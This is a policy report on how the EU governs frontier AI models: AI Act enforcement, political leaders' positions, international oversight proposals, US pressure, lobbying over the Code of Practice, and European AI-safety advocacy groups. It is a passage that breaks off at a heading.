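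But EU law would not have solved the whole problem, because the AI Office has no clear right to test a model that is not on the EU market. A model offered only to American organisations, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was, probably falls into that category. British testing depends on a developer's goodwill and EU testing on its wish to sell in Europe, and the US government can interfere with both. Earlier in 2026 it had already blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard.

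The British government is moving slightly towards mandatory rules. It plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. It is not yet clear which organisations would have to report.

On present evidence, the British approach is better at finding out what a new model can do, while the EU's is better suited to making a developer fix a problem after launch. The two can support each other where AISI publishes its results. For example, the Scientific Panel could cite a British test in a qualified alert, and the AI Office could then run its own evaluation of the model.

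## What do Europe's political leaders want to do about frontier AI?

Many European leaders now want international oversight of frontier AI. They also want Europe to catch up with the United States and China, but disagree about whether strict enforcement of the AI Act would help or hinder that. They can change the law, set the AI Office's budget and make it politically easier or harder for the Commission to fine an American company, but they don't run the Office's investigations.

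### Von der Leyen's call to slow down

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for slower development of frontier models in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that her main worries were that new models would soon let Europe's adversaries hack on a scale its leaders had never thought possible, and that self-improving models could become dangerous.

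She was following the industry's lead. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that companies should slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had agreed, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026).

Von der Leyen promised to invite the main frontier developers to discuss how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She also committed the EU to working with Canada, the UK and others on testing models, verification, early warning and security. *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (Reuters, in Business Standard, 2026) described this as backing a pause. That goes further than her words, since she announced a meeting and partnerships but no limit on what companies may build.

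The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, could still help by telling developers which agreements it would accept. Rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law, and Amodei has asked the US government to loosen its antitrust rules for safety work. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's request a red flag. He fears that a few Silicon Valley companies would set rules that keep competitors out.

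Von der Leyen has been less consistent about whether Europe needs its own frontier models. In September she said Europe could get the most value from the technology without developing it. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission said European AI was essential to the continent's independence. By 30 November she had partly returned to the 2025 position. She said Europe might be behind in building frontier models and needed to "speed up", and that relying on foreign AI would leave its progress "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. She can want everyone to slow down and Europe to catch up, but a successful European developer would add another competitor to the race.

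Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, is seeking an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and will probably happen again, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

### The industrial AI blueprint

On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe gave von der Leyen a plan for using AI in European industry. Snabe, a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP, has been the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI since June. He thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

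The blueprint contains ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. They focus on health care, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa* reports that the EU attracted only 5–6% of the world's private investment in AI in the previous year and has less than 5% of global computing capacity. Snabe wants to raise the computing share to 15%. Since capacity is also growing elsewhere, Europe would have to more than triple its own to reach that share.

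In IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), Snabe names four conditions for faster progress: simpler rules, easier data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted funding. Simpler rules would not necessarily reduce the duties of frontier developers. A hospital or factory that uses AI is more likely to struggle with the rules for high-risk systems, which the AI Omnibus has already postponed. Certification could even add a check on models.

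The plan is a non-binding roadmap, as The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) points out. The Commission will study it and report on progress in March 2027, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*.

### The European Parliament

Parliament can question commissioners, and its vote on the 2027 budget will help decide whether the AI Office gets its extra enforcement staff, but it cannot order the Office to open a case.

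Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties share responsibility for the AI Act. They set up a joint working group to monitor how the Commission applies it. Its first co-chairs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who had helped negotiate the Act, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who steered the AI Omnibus through Parliament with McNamara, wants simpler rules so that European companies can compete. Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member from the pan-European party Volt, and Lukas Sieper, a German member outside the political groups, are pushing for tougher enforcement. They signed an open letter to the European Council with three non-profits and several researchers. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations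 and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

Roberta Metsola, the European Parliament's president, puts more emphasis on investment. She said in November that she hated "the mantra that Europe has somehow lost the AI race" and called for Europe to unlock capital, according to Yeni Şafak's *European leaders gather for informal meeting on AI, Ukraine*.

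#### Who pays for the damage?

Axel Voss, the German conservative who wants a much larger AI Office, has also pushed for stronger liability rules. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove in court that an AI system had harmed them. Voss was in charge of the proposal in Parliament when the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. He objected that the resulting legal uncertainty would benefit large technology companies.

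The EU's new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. But only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury or damaged property, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

Europe's heads of government have not yet settled what to do about frontier AI. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, asked in November who should be responsible when a chain of AI agents causes an accident and no human controls each step. He also worried that regulation could slow Europe in an intense economic contest, according to Cotidianul's *Consiliul European informal de la Dublin*.

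### The Dublin meeting

Dan was speaking after the EU's first summit on AI, an informal meeting of the European Council in Dublin on 13 November. The leaders heard from two guests with very different messages.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned Europe's leaders about "runaway AI" and urged Europe to take the lead on global governance. Von der Leyen said the discussion had compared AI to medicines, which companies must test intensively before they sell them, according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Taken literally, the analogy would require regulators to approve frontier models before release, as they do medicines. That would go well beyond the AI Act, under which a developer can release a frontier model without the AI Office's permission.

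Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, told the leaders that Europe already had the technology and talent to lead but needed speed, money and close coordination between governments, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). French president Emmanuel Macron agreed and wanted Europe to give its own companies their first big contracts. Estonia and Finland asked for a joint EU system to respond to serious AI incidents.

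The leaders took no major decisions. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, said afterwards that Europe needed much more funding and that its experience with the AI Act could help shape international standards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Von der Leyen estimated that "tech sovereignty" would require at least €500 billion of investment.

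The EU plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres where companies could train advanced models, and hopes to mobilise about €30 billion for them. The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* reported that the plan had stalled because governments were arguing over the 2028–2034 budget. EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, in Belgium, according to The Brussels Times.

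### One international body or two?

Finland and Norway have proposed one international body, and Canada has proposed another. The two proposals are easy to confuse because Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, supports both.

#### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models reach certain levels of capability.

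The text has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, though some reports counted 22 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states took part. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb and Støre deliberately left out any demand for a slowdown or pause. Von der Leyen therefore signed a milder text than the speech she had given five days earlier.

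Stubb would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He has left the form open so that countries wary of the UN don't reject the idea outright.

#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Carney suggested his board in mid-September. He modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, through which governments, central banks and regulators monitor the world's financial system and make recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before release to check that they work as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

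A few willing governments could set up a board of this kind without a treaty, while IAEA-style inspections would need wide agreement and legal rights of access. But the Financial Stability Board cannot force its members to act. Canada's board would depend on developers' consent, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, unless national laws required developers to submit their models.

The board does not yet exist, so no country has formally joined it. On 3 December, Solomon called it urgent but would not confirm that it would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The open letter to the European Council calls for the EU to support the board.

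#### The Paris Call

France did not sign the Finnish–Norwegian text. Macron instead gathered governments and company heads on 9 November to agree the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Its signatories will consider a new mechanism for international cooperation, but the call creates no new body. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public database and to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.

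Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. They agreed to independent testing and to having ways to shut down their systems. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

| Country | Finnish–Norwegian call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |
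| Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Spain | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| China, Italy, Poland, UK, US | No | No |

The table shows who had signed each text at its launch, and both remain open to new signatories. The Paris Call signatories are from BetaKit's list, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also includes Japan.

Neither text is binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call, but that voluntary commitments had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow up on them. The EU already has a regulator that can follow up within its own market. Several of the Paris promises, such as independent evaluation and incident reporting, overlap with the commitments of the Code of Practice's signatories.

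### American pressure

The US government opposes this kind of international oversight. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the UN that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

France, which chairs the G7 this year, also tried to set up a group of G7 governments to test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. According to France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, the six members other than the United States were ready to issue a joint statement, but the US declined and asked them to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the French plan vague and said it risked needless bureaucracy. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that France intends to try again in December.

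The US government has also threatened the EU directly over its digital rules. In December 2025, less than two weeks after the Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. A week later, the US barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. Neither step concerned the AI Act's rules for GPAI models, but the Commission has to expect a similar response if it fines an American AI developer.

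In June 2026 the Commission proposed measures on chips, cloud services and AI meant to reduce dependence on American technology without provoking a conflict. IIEA's *EU Review* (2026) notes that critics thought the package might achieve neither aim.

#### After the midterms

In November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement, hoping that Trump is now weaker. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance but would take time.

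That caution seems right, because Trump still conducts foreign policy and a Democratic Congress cannot make him join an international body. The UK may have a better opening, because it takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for an AI "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He has not yet decided what it would contain, and he too faces an American government that resists international regulation, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

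### Would strict enforcement hurt Europe?

One argument critics make against strict enforcement is that it would slow Europe's growth. The evidence for this is weak for frontier models. Snabe's figures point to a shortage of investment and computing power, and Mensch reportedly asked in Dublin for speed, funding and coordination. The strictest duties also fall mainly on American developers, and many European companies are their customers and would benefit from properly tested models. The signatories of the open letter also think enforcement would help European business.

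The other argument, that fines would damage American goodwill toward Europe, is more serious. The US government can retaliate through trade or restrict access to the best models, which European companies need to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Von der Leyen has warned about this kind of reliance on foreign AI.

However, being lenient with developers does not guarantee access, as the White House's September request to withhold new models from the UK's institute showed. Weak enforcement would also harm Europe if a poorly controlled model attacked its companies or public services.

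American pressure could still delay a case against a developer. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade deals and also decides whether to fine developers, so commissioners voting on a fine would know which European exporters might suffer for it.

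## Who wrote the Code of Practice, and whose views prevailed?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice. Developers had no vote but had leverage, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign it. They got much of what they wanted on copyright and discrimination, but failed to make outside evaluation voluntary.

### The chairs and the process

The AI Office picked five chairs and eight vice-chairs from experts who had applied, and required them to be free of financial interests. They led four working groups:

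| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante, a research foundation), Alexander Peukert (law professor, Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford), Céline Castets-Renard (law professor, Ottawa) |
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford), Alexander Zacherl (formerly at the UK's AI institute) |
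| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center, Berlin), Nitarshan Rajkumar (Cambridge) |
| Governance | Marietje Schaake (Stanford, former Dutch member of the European Parliament) | Anka Reuel (Stanford), Markus Anderljung (Centre for the Governance of AI) |

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. They included model developers, companies that build on their models, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. Participants could comment on each draft in working-group meetings or in writing. National governments followed the work through the AI Board.

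Developers could do all of this too, and they had separate workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, on 19 December 2024 and on 11 March 2025. They received 354 written responses to the first and 336 to the second. The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final Code came out on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board approved it three weeks later.

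The text became simpler during drafting. The December draft had 21 commitments, many with performance indicators such as a target percentage. The March draft had 18 commitments and no indicators. The final Code has 12 commitments.

### Three provisions, four versions

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Expected, with no listed exceptions | Only if the model may add new risk or the developer lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exemptions |
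| Risks that developers must always assess | Six, including discrimination | Five, including discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four |
| Training data obtained from others | Check copyright before signing a contract | Check copyright | Make reasonable efforts to get information | No separate measure |

#### Outside evaluation

The chairs' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before the release of any model with systemic risk. The AI Office or another suitable evaluator could do the testing.

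The chairs reported in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that some participants wanted stricter rules on outside testing, while others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Developers argued that there were few qualified evaluators and that the work might be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared that outside testing would become a system of approval before release.

The chairs limited the duty to use outside evaluators. It applied only to risks for which a developer could not show that its model was at least as safe as those already on the market, or which the developer lacked the expertise or information to assess itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found no suitable evaluator could rely on its own tests. Developers could also reject an evaluator's recommendations if they recorded the disagreement.

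Another change addressed the fear of pre-approval more directly. Under the November draft, a developer would have had to send the AI Office its safety report before releasing a model. In December the chairs moved the deadline to the release itself and only encouraged developers to send the report two weeks earlier.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) again made outside assessment the default and required developers to justify leaving it out. An unsigned company paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional, citing Recital 114 of the AI Act, which allows for internal or external testing.

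Microsoft probably wrote this paper. The German parliament's register of lobbyists lists it in a file (Lobbyregister, 2025). The file's time stamp matches, to the second, a change to the register's entry for Microsoft's German subsidiary (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

The request failed. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must use independent external evaluators unless their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Both exemptions resemble ones in the December draft, so developers kept their main concessions, but external evaluation is still required in all other cases.

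Under the first exemption, a company that releases a new version every few months might repeatedly avoid outside testing because each version is similar enough to the last, even if the changes add up to a much more capable model. In its first requests for information, in August 2026, the AI Office asked developers about their outside evaluations, which suggests that it does not intend to let the exemptions make the rule ineffective.

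#### The list of risks

The November draft listed six systemic risks:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

In December the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight, which left five risks on the list. They also added a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and other threats to fundamental rights.

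Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Google and Microsoft then asked to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the weaker category. The campaign group, which investigated the drafting with the German organisation LobbyControl, found identical wording in papers the two companies sent to national governments. It concluded that they had coordinated their positions, though both could have copied the passage from a trade association.

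In March the chairs changed the draft so that developers had to assess discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-speech organisation that took part in the drafting, objected that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to Henna Virkkunen to express "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening the law.

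The timing suggests that the companies persuaded the chairs, but there was also a legal case for the change. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even much weaker models can discriminate against job applicants. Critics can reply that the definition also names fundamental rights. Several of the experts who led the work on risk specialized in the dangers of advanced AI, and they may have found the companies' argument convincing on its merits.

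The companies did not get everything they asked for. The paper probably written by Microsoft also asked the chairs to make assessing harmful manipulation optional, on the grounds that manipulation depends heavily on the finished product and is hard to measure in a model alone. The final Code still requires every developer of a systemic-risk model to assess it, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Developers must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they have much more freedom to conclude that a model poses none.

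#### Copyright

Copyright caused the fiercest dispute. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called the copyright chapter "make or break" in a paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. A participant from a non-profit told the Observatory that companies had also resisted outside evaluation, but not nearly as hard.

EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Under the first draft, developers would have had to:

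- check how a supplier had dealt with opt-outs before signing a contract for its data;
- ensure that they had lawful access to the protected works they copied;
- use only web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may not copy;
- take reasonable steps to keep crawlers away from pirate sites;
- give the AI Office information about their data sources and permissions on request.

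The December draft softened the lawful access commitment to "reasonable and proportionate efforts". Another unsigned paper in the same register file, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, called for removing this measure and one other. It argued that developers would have to prove their compliance in advance, reversing the burden of proof. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes very similar wording from Google's and Microsoft's lobby papers.

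The chairs gave way on much of this in March. A developer no longer had to carry out "due diligence" on other companies' data sets, only to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. The final Code has no separate measure on such data. Its rules on lawful access cover a developer's own web crawling, so they barely address a collection of books that a company buys or downloads. Copyright law still applies to that collection, but the Code gives the AI Office less to check.

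Rights holders kept some protection. Signatories must respect robots.txt, take technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and name a contact for complaints.

The European Writers' Council's main concern was that authors cannot tell whether a developer has used their books. Nina George, its honorary president, argued that without a list of individual titles, authors can neither complain nor check whether a developer has respected their opt-outs. The Code never came close to requiring such a list.

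### Did developers have better access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their study on 30 April 2025, while the chairs were finishing the text. They based it on interviews with participants and on confidential lobby papers. Their main finding was that developers had "structural advantages".

The groups reported that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, were invited to the developers' workshops and made up nearly half of the invitees. Some 350 other organisations could not attend. Participants said they never received the minutes that the organisers had promised to share.

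In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Short deadlines also favoured organisations with large policy teams. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the process. The organisers had not given Nicole Pfister Fetz, the secretary general of the European Writers' Council, a full list of participants, so she wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the Code would be even weaker without them.

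The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of the process, according to which developers were invited to workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

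A better defence is that the Code is addressed to developers, who know best whether a measure is workable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers.

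The study shows convincingly that access was unequal, but it does not show how much the workshops changed the text. Google and Microsoft sent their request on discrimination to national governments, which had their own meetings with the chairs, so the companies might have got what they wanted without any workshops.

Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in June that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and seen the latest text when other participants had not. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They argued that some people in the EU had come to judge the Code by how many large companies would sign, so companies could weaken it by threatening not to.

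#### The consultants

The AI Office also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that both consultancies had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services.

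CEPS's paying members include large technology companies, though the complaint focused on the consultancies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may still be a political problem. Participants said the contractors organised meetings and summarised written comments for the chairs. This work is less influential than drafting, but a summary can still affect which arguments the chairs notice.

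### Too heavy or too weak?

Meta called the December draft "regulatory overreach" and had announced by February 2025, five months before the final text existed, that it would not sign. In the spring, the US government's mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the Code. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft encouraging but said it still required too much reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

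The final version partly satisfied some critics. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, welcomed it as simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts, but still found the testing duties broad and vague and the paperwork excessive.

The companies probably overstated the burden of complying. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, judged even the most demanding parts of that draft mostly feasible for big companies. Most of the leading Western developers later signed a lighter version.

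Writers and publishers had the opposite complaint. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Creators are in a weaker position than developers because the Code does not need their signatures.

### Who can change the Code now?

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. According to the European Commission (2025), signatories will receive any new text and can decide whether to sign it. They can also withdraw at any time. Developers will therefore have the same leverage over a revision as they had over the original.

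In the meantime, the AI Office chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. Campaign groups and rights holders have no equivalent forum for the Code.

A dispute over energy reporting shows how hard it is to correct a single clause of the Code. The AI Act requires developers to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date, but a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only approve or reject the Code as a whole. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026).

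The European Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain that position and how it would decide whether to give the Code "general validity" through an implementing act (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Nemitz and Oueslati had argued that the Commission could take this step, perhaps with a stricter text, even if the companies refused to sign. That would have made the companies' signatures much less useful as a bargaining chip.

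#### From code to standard

The European standards bodies write harmonised standards, such as the one that could eventually replace the Code, at the Commission's request.

For AI, the work takes place in Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organisations. National standards bodies send delegations, and many of the experts work for technology companies or consultancies. Organisations that represent consumers and workers can contribute but have no vote.

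In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, not GPAI models. A standard to replace the Code would need a separate request, and the committee has already taken longer than planned on the high-risk standards.

Moving the rules to a standards committee would change who writes them. The people who wrote the Code had to be free of financial interests, while standards committees rely on experts whose employers may have to follow the standards. The Ombudswoman is also examining how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the development of AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

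## Which organisations work on severe risks from advanced models?

A small number of think tanks, research centres and campaign groups in Europe work on the risk of large-scale harm from frontier models. They have presented technical arguments to the officials who write the rules, and several of their people now sit on the EU's advisory bodies. They have had less success persuading the Commission to enforce the rules forcefully. Critics object that a few donors pay for much of their work and that the work draws attention away from harm AI already does.

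| Group | Based in | Main work in this field |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | United States, with an EU policy team | Comments on draft rules; AI Act website and newsletter |
| The Future Society | United States and Brussels | Advice on enforcing the AI Act |
| Pour Demain | Switzerland and Brussels | Policy recommendations on GPAI models |
| SaferAI | France | Ratings of developers' risk management; technical standards |
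| Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | Future scenarios; plans for a European AI laboratory |
| CeSIA | France | Policy advice, research and public outreach |
| KIRA Center | Berlin | Policy advice on advanced AI |
| Apollo Research | London | Tests for deceptive behaviour in models |
| GovAI | United Kingdom | Research on AI governance |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge | Research on evaluating AI and on its risks |
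| CEPS | Brussels | General EU policy, including AI |
| interface | Berlin | Technology policy, including AI and online platforms |
| ControlAI | London | Campaign to ban superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Netherlands, with groups elsewhere | Campaign to pause frontier development |

The smaller groups often do several jobs. SaferAI, founded in 2023, rates how well developers manage risk and tries to quantify the danger from models that help hackers. Its founder is also a technical expert at the standards bodies ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, according to the OECD's profile *Siméon Campos*. That could give SaferAI a say in any European standard that replaces the Code of Practice. Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI, assessed the group on Manifund, a website where donors explain which projects they fund. He found it reputable and well informed, but worried that inexperienced leaders were taking on too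 many projects.

The Centre for Future Generations is larger, with the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025, but advanced AI is only one of its four main programmes, alongside biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. Its best-known AI proposal is a joint European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, called a "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory near Geneva. The centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) credits its blueprint with helping to move the idea to the top of the EU agenda. Von der Leyen had suggested the idea in 2024, before the centre published either of its two reports on the subject, so it is difficult to tell how much the blueprint added.

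CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers when it introduced itself in *Announcing CeSIA*. It worked on the Code of Practice, advised the French government on setting up an AI institute, and was building tests for the systems that monitor models. It also tries to reach the general public, and a French YouTuber it advised made a video that got three million views.

Arguing for safety rules can be difficult in France. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a French government commission saw an American rule requiring cloud companies to report foreigners' large training runs as an attempt to slow foreign competitors and reinforce American domination.

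### Build, regulate or stop?

Several of these groups want Europe to build advanced AI as well as regulate it. In November 2025 CeSIA, Yoshua Bengio, researchers at Oxford, Uppsala and two German technical universities, and others published a blueprint for countries to develop advanced AI together. They warned that countries without their own models or computing hardware would have to choose between "dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025).

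The Centre for Future Generations welcomed a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a non-profit European developer. The centre's paper *Frontier AI initiative* sets conditions for success, including a clear mission and strong security. In *AI preparedness*, the centre recommends public money for research that makes models harder to misuse.

PauseAI and ControlAI would rather stop the race to build advanced AI than have Europe join it. PauseAI wants an international pause on training the most powerful models, while ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A well-run public laboratory might take fewer risks than a private company, but it would still make AI more capable, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can yet build such systems safely.

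PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* shows that the campaigners have found some sympathy in Brussels. It also quotes a speaker who claimed that eight out of ten top AI researchers are convinced that artificial general intelligence will lead to a loss of control. That figure depends heavily on who counts as a top researcher, and repeating it may make a campaign less credible to technical officials.

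### How they reach officials

Much of the practical work consists of commenting on draft rules that few other people read. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) responded to the Commission's draft procedure for cases against model developers, arguing that evaluators' access to a model affects how rigorous their tests are and how far others can trust the findings. The final regulation lets the Commission demand a model's weights, which is the kind of access the institute was concerned with, but there is no public evidence that its comments led to this provision.

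In November, Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš of the Future of Life Institute commented on the equivalent draft for AI systems. They asked for better protection of informants and for time limits that treat the parties equally. Such details can determine whether a case survives in court.

Groups also use consultations to promote their own ideas. In *RAISE the bar*, a response to a Commission consultation on AI in science, the Centre for Future Generations argued that the EU's planned research council could become the research arm of the centre's proposed CERN for AI.

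Uuk also writes a fortnightly newsletter on the AI Act. Uuk (2026) claims in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that more than 60,000 professionals use the institute's online resources on the Act every week. The institute has an interest in reporting a high figure, but others rely on its work. When the Act's transparency rules took effect in August, the University of Copenhagen's *The AI Act and the Transparency rules* (2026) referred readers to the newsletter for an explanation.

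The newsletter covers much more than catastrophic risk, including a parliamentary study of AI and crime and interface's analysis of ChatGPT's legal position. This range probably makes it more useful to officials than a campaign bulletin, but an advocacy group still chooses the stories and how to summarise them.

#### People who change sides

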